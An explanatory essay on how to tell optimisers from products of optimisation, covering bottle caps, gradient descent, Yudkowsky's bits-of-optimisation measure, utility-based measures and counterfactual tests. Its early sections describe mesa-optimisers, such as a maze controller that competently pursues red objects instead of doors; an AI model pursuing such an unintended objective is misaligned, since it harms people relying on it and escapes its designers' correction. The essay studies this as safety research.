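# Optimisers and their products: telling what optimises from what was optimised

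## What is an optimiser, and why would anyone need a test for one?

An optimiser, roughly, is a system that steers towards outcomes that score well by some standard. A chess program looking for a winning move is one, and so is an engineer looking for a cheaper way to build a bridge. A product of an optimiser is something that exists, or has its form, because an optimiser made it or kept it. A bottle cap, for example, was designed to keep water in, but it does so by being a rigid piece of plastic of the right size, without comparing or searching for anything. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, uses this example and credits it to Abram Demski. Most people find it obvious that the cap is not an optimiser, but it is harder to write down a general rule that excludes the cap and also classifies livers, evolution and neural networks sensibly.

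An *objective function* is a rule that scores every possible outcome with a number. In computer science, as Alex Flint explains in *The ground of optimization* (2020), an optimisation problem consists of an objective function and a range of candidates to search, and an optimisation algorithm is a program that outputs the best candidate or something close to it. Engineers use the word more broadly. In Flint's example, once the owners of a nail factory decide to measure it by how fast it makes nails for a given cost, anyone rearranging the machines is working on an optimisation problem. Some objective functions give good outcomes high numbers and others give them low ones. The choice doesn't matter, because flipping the sign turns one kind into the other.

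Flint also works through a case small enough to do by hand, finding the square root of two. Take the objective function (x² − 2)², where low is good. It reaches zero, its lowest value, when x is √2. *Gradient descent*, the standard method for training neural networks, gets there without trying every number: it computes the slope of the function at the current guess and moves the guess a little way downhill. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, gives the rule for a single step as

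w_new = w − η∇L(w),

where w is the current guess, L the objective function, ∇L its slope and η the size of the step. The slope of (x² − 2)² is 4x(x² − 2). From a first guess of x = 1, with a step size of 0.001, the rule gives

1 − 0.001 × 4 × 1 × (1² − 2) = 1.004.

The score falls from 1 to about 0.984. The next step starts from 1.004, and after roughly 1,300 steps the slope is so close to zero that Flint's program stops, with x at 1.41421356.

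Training a neural network works the same way, but with a large set of adjustable *weights* in place of a single x. The objective function measures how badly the network does its task, and gradient descent searches for weights that make the network do it well. A search can also run over things other than numbers. A planning program goes through possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and picks one whose predicted result scores well.

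### What a thing is for, and what it aims at

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) brought the bottle cap to a wider readership, using it to distinguish a system's purpose from its goal. A system's *purpose* is what someone or something optimised it to do, and its *goal* is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. The cap has a purpose because a person searched possible designs for one that would hold water in a bottle. It has no goal because, on the paper's definition, only a system that runs its own search has one. Much the same is true of an ordinary network that labels photographs. Gradient descent optimised it to make few errors, but the finished network labels each picture by a fixed series of calculations and in general optimises nothing while doing so.

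A purpose in this sense is a fact about an object's history. Suppose one bottle cap was made in a factory and another, with the same shape and material, formed by accident when some plastic melted. Only the factory cap has a purpose, although both keep water in a bottle equally well and no examination of the plastic would tell them apart. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, a goal is instead a fact about what is happening inside the object now, so examining the object could in principle reveal it.

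The difference matters most when circumstances change. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides about how best to think of individual organisms, uses taste buds as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and badly needed. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, yet the same taste buds lead people to ice cream. Taste buds can't detect that a liking for sugar no longer brings the benefit that caused it to evolve.

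People can plan for ends that evolution never favoured. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser whose objective is, roughly, to pass on genes. Most of what it produced, including plants, only carries out heuristics that evolution selected. Human brains run their own searches, and few people care how common their genes become, so a couple may decide after careful thought to have no children. In this case, one optimiser has produced another with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and warn that it does not hold up under close scrutiny, but it does show that this can happen.

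### Filan's worry

Filan wants a test because the same thing could happen inside a computer without the programmer noticing. His example comes from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by giving it a numerical reward for what it does in some environment. The training process is called the *base optimiser* because it selects a *controller* for high reward. The controller here is a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions. Suppose it chooses its actions by running a search that scores options on some other quantity, one that has so far risen and fallen with the reward. The controller then contains an *internal optimiser*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer" ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). Filan would be wary of using such a controller, since it might push the world into a strange and unwelcome state.

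Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example using mazes. Every door in the training mazes is red, and the controller earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A controller that searches for routes to doors earns full reward, and so does one that searches for routes to anything red. Both behave the same way in these mazes, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. In new mazes where the doors are blue and various other objects are red, the door-seeker goes to the doors, while the red-seeker goes to the red objects just as skilfully. That skill distinguishes this case from an ordinary malfunction. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger contrasted a model that cannot solve larger mazes at all with one that solves them but heads for the wrong spot. A model that competently pursues the wrong objective can do much more than one that gets lost.

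Nobody set up the base optimiser to produce a controller that searches, so we need a reason to expect one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search can be the more compact solution. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze takes much less space than a list of every turning in one long, complicated maze. A training process that favours compact solutions might therefore arrive at the general procedure even if it used only one maze. This depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a search would add nothing. The argument makes internal optimisers plausible for some tasks, but it does not establish that any particular network contains one, and Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative.

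In the interview, Filan asked why the controller couldn't be trained on the very situations it will meet. Hubinger answered that this is impossible because the world keeps changing, even if only the date is different. He also didn't think that continuing to train the controller while it works would remove the difficulty, because it must act in each new situation before it can be corrected. This hardly matters for a maze-runner, which someone can retrain the same day. Hubinger is concerned about actions so bad that no later correction can repair them, so his answer is stronger the more damage the controller could do.

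### A test that works before the system runs

For this reason Filan wants a definition of optimisation that one can check against a program's source code before anyone runs the program. This requirement rules out defining an optimiser as a system that people can't usefully predict by following its mechanism, but can predict by assuming it does nearly as well as possible on some objective. Given enough patience, anyone with the source code can work out a program's behaviour mechanically, so the program would stop being an optimiser as soon as somebody had the code and the means to do this. That is absurd, and it makes the definition useless to a programmer who has the code and wants to know what is in it.

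The square-root program suggests what a check could look like. Filan explained that he regards gradient ascent, the uphill version of the same method, as an optimisation algorithm because he can tell that each step improves the score a bit. A reader of Flint's few lines of code can tell this too, without running them. But whether every step improves the score depends on the settings. Change the step size from 0.001 to 0.5 and the first step jumps from 1 to 3, where the score is 49, far worse than the starting score of 1. Cohen notes that gradient descent oscillates even on quadratic functions if they curve too sharply. Most people would still want to call it an optimisation algorithm in these cases. A trained network is much harder to check, because it consists of a great many weights and no line of code in which a programmer has written down an objective.

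*Defining optimization*, a page on the research wiki of the agent-theory group Dovetail, separates the two parts of Filan's request, a formal definition of optimisation and a method for detecting it. A definition would settle whether a given system is optimising, but it might not give anyone a practical way to find out. That also requires a method, perhaps one that relies on approximations. The page reports that no accepted formal definition exists. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, and Filan, reviewing his post some time after writing it, knew of no definition that met his demand.

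Bottle caps are part of the reason a test is needed. Dovetail's *Optimization* summarises optimisation in one line as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Taken literally, this fits a bottle cap fairly well, because the cap keeps water that could otherwise end up almost anywhere in the small space inside the bottle. *Defining optimization* accordingly lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases.

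### Optimiser, product, objective

We can avoid much of the confusion by asking three separate questions: whether an object is an optimiser, whether an optimiser produced it, and what objective that earlier optimiser was pursuing. The square-root program is both an optimiser and the product of one. It lowers (x² − 2)², whereas the programmer who wrote it wanted a usable value of √2. These objectives are different, and pursuing the first serves the second only if the programmer made no mistake.

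People tend to mistake a product for an optimiser when the product performs well. OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, competed at roughly professional level and appeared to be trying to win. Hubinger guessed in 2021 that it had no very coherent objective inside and consisted largely of heuristics, which gradient descent had selected because they won games. If he was right, OpenAI Five was the product of an optimiser for winning at Dota 2 but was not itself an optimiser for winning. He called this a guess because the system's behaviour alone could not settle the question.

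Other cases are hard to classify even for someone who knows exactly how the thing works. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski considers a guided missile that keeps a simple model of where its target is and corrects its course by a formula, though he is not sure real missiles work this way. Such a missile steers towards an outcome without comparing one course with another. It is an optimiser if steering towards a high score is enough, but not if an optimiser has to search, so any definition must settle which of these is required.

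The problem with asking which objective a thing serves is that there is always some answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick does perfectly on the objective of behaving exactly as that brick behaves. A more serious proposal, which Filan restates and rejects in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, is that a system optimises for a goal whenever the goal would be achieved less well if the system were absent or scrambled. By that rule, Filan's liver is optimising his bank balance, since without a working liver he would be dead and earning nothing.

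## Can optimisation be measured by how unlikely its results are?

The rule that Filan rejects depends on how much worse a goal would fare without the system. Yudkowsky had proposed a way to quantify this ten years before Filan's post. Optimisers bring about results that would otherwise be unlikely, so in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he measures the strength of optimisation by how unlikely the result would have been without it.

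The calculation ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. The score is minus the base-two logarithm of that share, which is the number of times the full set must be halved to leave that share. For example, if there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second best, two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the system scores 2 *bits of optimisation*. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. A result that only one random try in a million would match or beat scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

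Outcomes are rarely equally likely. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, therefore use a *default distribution*, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimisation took place. The measure then becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default distribution. Take a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits.

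Bits add up across independent tasks, so an optimiser's score can grow without the optimiser becoming any stronger. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits for one solution and 6 bits for two. The reader suggested treating the total as the amount of optimisation the machine has exerted, and its expected score on a single attempt as its power.

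### What the number leaves out

To compute the score, we need a ranking and a default distribution as well as the outcome. Changing either the ranking or the distribution can change the score completely. If we reverse the ranking of the eight outcomes, the result that scored 3 bits scores 0. Knowing that an optimiser is skilled doesn't tell us which ranking is right, either. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that two minds that predict the world very well will tend to make similar predictions, but two minds that steer very well may head for different places. The default probability of the same outcome can also differ from place to place. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert.

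The score also describes an outcome without identifying what produced it. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a vehicle, so a Corolla scores an enormous number of bits. But the car did not search for its own design. Yudkowsky spoke of "optimization processes" partly for this reason. He noted that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. The score can show that optimisation happened somewhere, but telling an optimiser from its product also requires finding out where it happened.

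The score also doesn't measure difficulty. Another reader compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. The first is to produce a string in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second is to produce a file that plays as a pleasant song. A song scores lower because many more strings qualify, but writing one is much harder than printing ten million zeros, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the zeros look easy because a person sees the short program at once. For someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed, the zeros would be harder than the song.

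The square-root program from the previous section scores about 26.6 bits on this measure, because a number picked at random between 0 and 2 would have a one in a hundred million chance of landing within a hundred-millionth of √2. The program gets that close with a few lines of arithmetic. In the comments on *Optimization*, someone who had worked on definitions of machine intelligence objected that very simple algorithms could earn massive scores this way without being powerful minds in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky replied that optimisation power is distinct from intelligence, which he takes to be *efficient* optimisation, so measuring intelligence requires dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The objection counts against his phrase "the power of a mind", but not against using the score to describe results.

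### When a goal explains something

If we may choose any ranking, anything can get the highest score, because we can put whatever happened at the top, as with the brick in the previous section. The economist Robin Hanson raised this in a comment on *Optimization*: unless something limits the preferences we may consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preference. He added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

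Yudkowsky replied that stating a goal takes information. He borrowed a version of Occam's razor called Minimum Message Length, under which the best theory of a system is the one that allows the shortest complete record of what the system did. The record consists of the theory and whatever details it fails to predict. Attributing a goal to the system adds a statement of what the system wants and how good it is at getting it. This is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the record by more than the length of that statement.

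Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. You could claim that a mind wanted exactly this sequence, but specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, as many as sending the flips themselves, so the claim doesn't shorten the message. Now suppose a chess program wins 1,000 games in a row against opponents of all kinds. If we start by assuming that a win is as likely as not, sending the list of results takes 1,000 bits. A few hundred bits might be enough to explain what winning is and that this program is very good at it, and the list then adds almost nothing to the message. The moves of each game still have to be sent, because knowing the goal doesn't tell the receiver how the program will reach it.

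Yudkowsky also explained why Hanson's problem rarely troubles us. Most things that we find useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and members of the same class, such as people, often want similar things. We can therefore infer a goal from some of the evidence and test the inference on the rest.

The criterion also deals with a statistical weakness in the raw score, which ignores how likely the result would be if an optimiser were present. A 10-bit result would arise only once in 1,024 tries without optimisation. But if we know that any optimiser in the area would manage at least 100 bits, the result is evidence *against* an optimiser, as a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* observed. The length of the whole message takes into account how likely the result is under each theory.

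Shortening the record is not enough, however. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always wants to land heads" shortens the record of its flips a great deal, but "the coin always lands heads" shortens it just as much without attributing wants to the coin. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description that does not mention optimisation.

Chess programs meet this further condition, at least for ordinary observers. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, makes the same observation about the world champion Garry Kasparov. A ball rolling down a mountain full of pits does not meet the condition, because the best way to predict where it will stop is to follow the slope and the ball's momentum from moment to moment. Assuming that the ball is trying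 to reach the bottom gives the wrong answer if it stops in a pit halfway down.

One commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this seemed to make gravity a genius, since nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that water under gravity never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. A chess player will give up a piece now to win the game later, and a pinball does nothing comparable. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on how each gets to its destination, whereas the score depends only on where they end up.

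### Counting how much better

A ranking shows which outcomes are better than others, but not by how much. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to include the size of the difference. They suggest that a system that reaches the second best of three outcomes should get more credit when that outcome is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

A *utility function* is an objective function whose numbers also determine choices between gambles. An agent with a utility function prefers whichever gamble has the higher *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double every utility or add 100 to each, the agent makes the same choices, so a sensible measure of optimisation should not change either.

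Their first attempt deals with this by measuring utility from the worst possible outcome. They calculate what fraction of the expected utility under the default distribution comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, then convert that fraction to bits as before. Shifting or stretching the utilities no longer affects the score, but changing how bad the worst outcome is still does. Suppose there are three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with a default probability of 1/3. The best outcome contributes two thirds of the total, so reaching it scores about 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to about 1.58 bits.

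In MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, as the worst outcome gets worse, the differences between the other outcomes become negligible and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, here log₂ 3. They write instead that a sufficiently terrible outcome can push the score as low as one likes, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding it. Either way, an impossible event changes the score, which is a serious fault. The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. The worst of three outcomes adds nothing to the total, so reaching the second best always scores 0 bits, however good it is.

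They also examined John Wentworth's method for treating utility maximisation as minimising description length. Each outcome x with utility u(x) is given a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x), and a code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average description length. Using this length to measure optimisation in bits makes the result depend on the scale chosen for utility, because one action beats another by exactly as many bits as units of expected utility. If two outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, their descriptions differ by 1 bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it makes the descriptions differ by 10 bits.

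In a follow-up that August, *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), they wrote down what they wanted from a measure:

- it changes smoothly with the probabilities and the utilities;
- multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference;
- adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference;
- it is zero if expected utility stays at its default level;
- it is higher for an action with a higher expected utility;
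- if one mixes two actions by chance, the mixture scores the corresponding average of their scores.

They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Their main result is that any measure that meets the six formal conditions is just expected utility on a particular scale, with zero set at the default. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the size of the gap between two fixed outcomes. Such a measure is usable, but it adds no information beyond the utilities themselves. The post's title claims an impossibility, which slightly overstates the result. "Interesting" has no formal definition, and the theorem leaves some freedom in how to choose the scale, so they call the result moderately strong evidence that no measure will meet all seven conditions.

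Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. The post shows one of these failures with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits. Tossing a fair coin between the worst and best outcomes has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits.

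Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the condition about mixtures. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, for good or ill, and scores the action by the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result. An action that changes the world greatly for a small gain therefore scores low. Garrabrant measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If a good outcome has a default chance of 50% and an action raises this to 90%, the action scores about 0.74 bits. Raising it to 100% scores infinitely many, because the divergence, as used here, is infinite when an action rules out something that could have happened by default. Yudkowsky's measure gives the guaranteed outcome 1 bit, which seems closer to what one would want.

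Measuring optimisation may not require utilities. Alex Altair, who has written a series of drafts on the subject, argues that optimising only means moving up a ranking. An agent needs numerical utilities when it has to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of the second best of five outcomes and a 30% chance of the fourth, against a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Gradient descent never faces such a choice, because it simply goes downhill. If Altair is right, the coin-toss example shows that Yudkowsky's measure is a poor guide to decisions, but the measure was not meant for that purpose.

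### Is it in the eye of the observer?

A commenter under Filan's post claimed that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who see them as such. He compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water. A bacterium moves towards sugar, grows, divides and dies, while a bubble moves towards lower pressure, grows, splits and vanishes at the surface. Few people would call the bubble an agent. The commenter thought this was because we understand how bubbles work and can make them whenever we like, and that bacteria would seem just as mechanical if we understood them equally well. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* makes a similar case with characters in video games, who seem less like agents the better a player can predict them.

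Filan answered with an algorithm that he understands completely. Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB, is a family of methods for a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know how much each one pays. Playing the machine with the best record so far is tempting, but a machine that has had only a few unlucky plays might really be better. A standard version of UCB gives each machine the score

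average payout + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of plays so far on all machines and n the number on this one, and always plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1. After 100 plays, machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 90 plays and machine B 0.4 over 10. A scores about 0.92 and B about 1.36, so UCB tries B. If B goes on averaging 0.4, its score falls as the plays mount up, and after 25 more of them UCB goes back to A.

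Filan could build a device that does this and understand it down to the physics, yet it still seemed to him to be an optimisation algorithm. The commenter replied that he did not know UCB well, but that it sounded like an agent following an algorithm, as a chess program does. People can also understand and copy a chess program at will, so he conceded a good deal. The bubble argument predicts that we will stop calling something an optimiser once we fully understand it. Filan's example shows that this need not happen, though it doesn't prove that there is an objective boundary between optimisers and everything else. Knowing more can even reveal a difference between the two original cases, since some bacteria compare sugar levels as they move and change course accordingly, while the surrounding water pushes a bubble upwards.

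Garrett Baker raised a related worry about Yudkowsky's score. If optimisation is a matter of surprise, an optimisation algorithm should stop counting as one for a programmer who knows where it will end up. Altair replied that the score depends on how unlikely the result would be without an optimiser, which doesn't change when we learn that there is one. The square-root program scores 26.6 bits for its author too, because knowing the code doesn't change the odds that a random number lies so close to √2. More knowledge can even raise the score. Someone who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, and lowers the default chance of tidiness from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, must credit the robot with another bit. One participant in the discussion suggested replacing imagined alternatives with an experiment in which the same messy room is set up twice, with and without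 the robot, and the results are recorded.

Baker was still dissatisfied, since nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis of an atom predicts the world. Altair answered that a measure is not a definition. We can measure how much of an object there is by its length, but "a thing that has length" does not define an object. He defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's bits measure how far it moves. This clears up the confusion in Baker's objection, but Altair's short definition does not settle which ordering to use. Every change moves a system up some ordering, so we still need a reason to prefer one, which is Hanson's problem again.

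Filan's own complaint, that such definitions break down once one has the source code, applies instead to the requirement that there be no better mechanical description. Yudkowsky openly calls this requirement epistemic, and accepts that a powerful enough mind could treat a human brain as so many moving parts. Yet in the comments he also called a program that provably plays perfect draughts the most powerful possible optimiser for that game, and said that its being deterministic or provably correct was "entirely irrelevant". These views are consistent if whether a thing optimises is a separate question from whether it is useful to describe it that way. But then the requirement cannot serve as the test that Filan wants. Without it, nothing excludes the coin that always lands heads, which scores 1 bit per flip against a fair coin.

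Even if we accept Altair's replies, choosing a default distribution requires us to know already which part of the world is the agent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to an airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To score the friend's driving, we might compare it with turning at random at every junction. *Meaning & Agency*, a later post quoted in a comment under *Optimisation Measures*, notes that this comparison is artificial. Yudkowsky actually believes that they will reach the airport whichever way his friend turns. To imagine a random driver, he has to forget that his friend is going anywhere while remembering everything else about the car and the roads, which requires him to have already identified his friend as the agent. The robot experiment has the same limitation, because somebody has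 to decide to remove the robot. If we remove Filan's liver instead, the same calculation assigns the liver many bits of optimisation for his bank balance.

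## Why does counting whatever helps a goal count too much?

The liver gets credit for Filan's savings because of an idea behind several definitions of optimisation: a system optimises for whatever would go much worse without it. This is the *counterfactual test*. For a system S and an objective function f, we can write it as a difference:

D = E[f with S present] − E[f with S absent or scrambled],

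where E stands for the expected score and "scrambled" means that S does something random instead. The larger D is, the more S counts as optimising f.

Filan says that definitions by Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld are of this type. Yudkowsky's measure compares probabilities, whereas D compares scores. Oesterheld's ethical aim in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) was to add up the preferences of everything in a world, which requires a way to work out what each object prefers. His worlds are cellular automata, collections of cells whose values change by fixed rules, and nothing in them is labelled as an agent.

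Oesterheld begins by imagining that we come across a very odd organism. We could put it in different environments and see which utility functions go up. But some quantities go up anyway. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, increases almost everywhere with or without the organism, so we would not usually say that the organism wants more of it. He captures this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

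P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Here u is a utility function and s is the fact that a certain structure exists at a certain time. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked that structure. P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal before we look at the structure, and P(s) is the probability of the structure averaged over all goals. P(u | s) is the degree to which the structure has u as its goal.

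### The bottle cap and the liver

An open bottle may lose its water because the water evaporates or someone knocks the bottle over. Suppose it has a 10% chance of still holding its water after a month, and a tight cap raises this to 98%. (These numbers, like the others in this section, are invented.) Let f be 1 if the water is still there and 0 if it isn't. Then D is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88, out of a possible 1. Filan also mentions a cap that is loose or has a hole in it. If such a cap keeps the water in 30% of the time, comparing the real cap with this scrambled one gives 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. The cap passes the test either way, so it counts as an optimiser. Filan thinks this is wrong because the cap is just a rigid object and its designer was the optimiser.

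Oesterheld's formula gives a similar answer. Imagine ten pieces of plastic that could sit on the bottle, only one of which seals it. A chooser who wants to keep the water in picks that piece 90% of the time, and a chooser who doesn't care picks it 10% of the time. If both attitudes are equally plausible to begin with, the cap has the goal of keeping water in to degree

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

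If five of the ten pieces sealed the bottle equally well, the first chooser would pick each of them only 18% of the time, and the figure would fall to about 0.64. The formula thus accounts for alternatives that would have worked as well.

Oesterheld deliberately gives objects like the cap a goal. He treats "u is the goal of this structure" and "u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure" as the same claim, whereas Hubinger and colleagues would call the second a purpose and deny that it implies the first. That entity is also hypothetical, so a cap formed by accident from melted plastic gets the same 0.9. This may suit an ethical theory on which, as Oesterheld writes, an object has no true intentions over and above its physical structure, but it doesn't help a programmer find out whether a controller is running a search.

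However, Filan did not find the bottle cap a very compelling counterexample, because it fails Yudkowsky's further condition: "a rigid object of this shape" describes it better than talk of optimisation does. But he was uneasy about this answer, because he thought a system could fall short of its objective in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and still be an optimiser. A route planner, for example, might compare hundreds of routes but have a bug that adds three kilometres for every bridge. Someone who knows only that it looks for short routes will often predict the wrong one, while someone with the code will always predict the right one. The code is therefore the better description, even though the planner is still searching.

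Filan therefore added a second counterexample, his liver, which nobody can describe simply as a rigid object. Suppose his bank account will hold $30,000 in a year if his liver works, but only the $10,000 already in it if his liver fails and he dies. D is then $20,000. We could try to exclude the liver by requiring an optimiser to do nearly as well as anything in its position could, but he points out that the liver would probably meet this requirement too. As long as the rest of his body works as it does, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer.

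D counts too much because it gives credit to everything that a result depends on. Filan's heart and lungs are as necessary to his income as his liver, so each of the three gets credit for the full $20,000, and together they get credit for three times the money at stake. The liver also gets credit for everything else Filan does by staying alive, including writing posts, playing games and running up dental bills, even though nobody wants the dental bills.

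Filan denies only that his liver optimises his *income*. In the original post he says it "sort of optimises some aspects of my digestion", and he later wrote that it does optimise something. He complains that the test picks out the wrong objective. One commenter replied that the test works if we read it as a test for things "downstream from an optimizer", which would make the liver a product of optimisation for income. Filan did not think this was right either.

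It is less clear how much the liver example damages Oesterheld's formula. Someone who wanted Filan to be rich would put a working liver in that part of his body, and so would someone who wanted him to digest his food. The same organ is expected under either goal, so the choice between them depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Oesterheld could assign a low prior probability to the bank-balance goal, because a bank balance is hard to define in terms of cells and their values. But he admits that these probabilities are ultimately subjective, so the formula alone does not give the right answer.

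### An objective that nothing can fail

The test also puts no limits on f, so any system can be given the objective of behaving exactly as it does, which is the objective Hubinger and colleagues gave the brick. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the brick scores 1 when it is there and 0 when it isn't. D is therefore 1, the highest possible value, so by this test the brick is a better optimiser than the bottle cap, which scored 0.88.

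*Defining optimization* lists this among its difficult cases. It is Hanson's problem from the previous section, and it also affects the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. According to the theorem, anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Consequentialists* considers the theorem far-reaching but says that people make little of it mainly because any physical object can trivially satisfy it. If so, satisfying the theorem can't be what defines an agent, because a brick would satisfy it too.

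Dovetail's researchers do not think the trivial objective seriously challenges definitions of optimisation, but they say a good definition has to deal with it. One way is to penalise objectives tailored to a particular case. Oesterheld suggests making P(u) smaller the more symbols it takes to write u in some programming language. An objective tailored to one exact pattern of cells then loses in prior plausibility roughly what it gains by fitting the pattern, as happened with the coin flips in the previous section.

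Another way is to require that a system be able to fail to reach its goal. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that explanations in terms of goals have to allow for error. We can say that an organ is not working properly or that a person is mistaken, but we don't talk about the movements of planets in this way. A brick can't fail at the goal of behaving as it does, because whoever chose that goal wrote it to fit whatever the brick did.

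Both remedies deal with the brick, but requiring that failure be possible doesn't rule out the liver, which can fail to keep Filan solvent. The penalty for complexity helps only if it happens to be larger for his bank balance than for his digestion. People cared about money long before they asked what livers optimise, so "a high bank balance" is at least not an objective made up to fit a liver.

### The Go master behind the player

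The counterfactual test can also miss a system that is optimising. Filan noticed this after his original post, and *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* takes the idea from a puzzle about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activated. Alice seems responsible for the shooting even though she couldn't have avoided it, so responsibility does not seem to require the ability to do otherwise.

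In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go. He imagines what would happen if he made various moves, and he plays the ones that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that Shin Jinseo, a famous Go master, is standing behind him. If Filan vanishes or starts to play really badly, Shin will take over and do even better. Say that Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Then for the objective of winning,

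D = 0.60 − 0.99 = −0.39.

For the objective of losing, D is 0.40 − 0.01 = +0.39, so according to the test Filan is optimising to lose. If Shin goes home, Filan's side forfeits when he vanishes, and D for winning becomes +0.60. Filan's thinking hasn't changed, and he may be making the same moves, but the test result has reversed because Shin, whom he never saw, has left.

Organs show the same pattern. Most people can live well with one kidney, so removing either of Filan's would barely reduce his income, and each kidney gets hardly any credit. His liver gets a great deal of credit because he has only one. D therefore measures how hard it would be to do without a thing. This often matches how much the thing is doing towards the goal, but the two can differ when the thing has a good substitute.

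We could try to fix the test by comparing Filan's play with a world in which he vanishes and Shin stays where he is, which restores the +0.60. But we would have to decide that Shin is a backup to be held still, and not an ordinary part of the situation like the board or the opponent. The change also wouldn't affect the liver's score.

A commenter under Filan's post defended the counterfactual approach differently. If Filan's ultimate goal were for his side to win, he would fail at it with every move he made instead of handing over to Shin, and a negative score would be fair. But Filan is more likely to want to win by himself, or to have fun. For the objective "Filan wins by his own moves", his score is 0.60 when he plays and 0 when he doesn't, so D is +0.60. The commenter saw that people could abuse this freedom to choose goals until everything counted as optimising for whatever it does,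 so he would allow only goals that are simple in some background language, such as the one people ordinarily use to describe the world.

This works for a player who knows that Shin is there and prefers to play anyway. But Filan doesn't know about Shin, so he might care only that his side wins and still go on playing, because as far as he can tell nobody else could take his place. The commenter recognised this difficulty and gave a purer example. A woman, also called Alice, has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates nice paintings, and have given her every kind of proof. In fact it destroys nice paintings. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If she destroys ten paintings a day, the test gives her a D of +10 a day for destroying paintings, although she wants the opposite.

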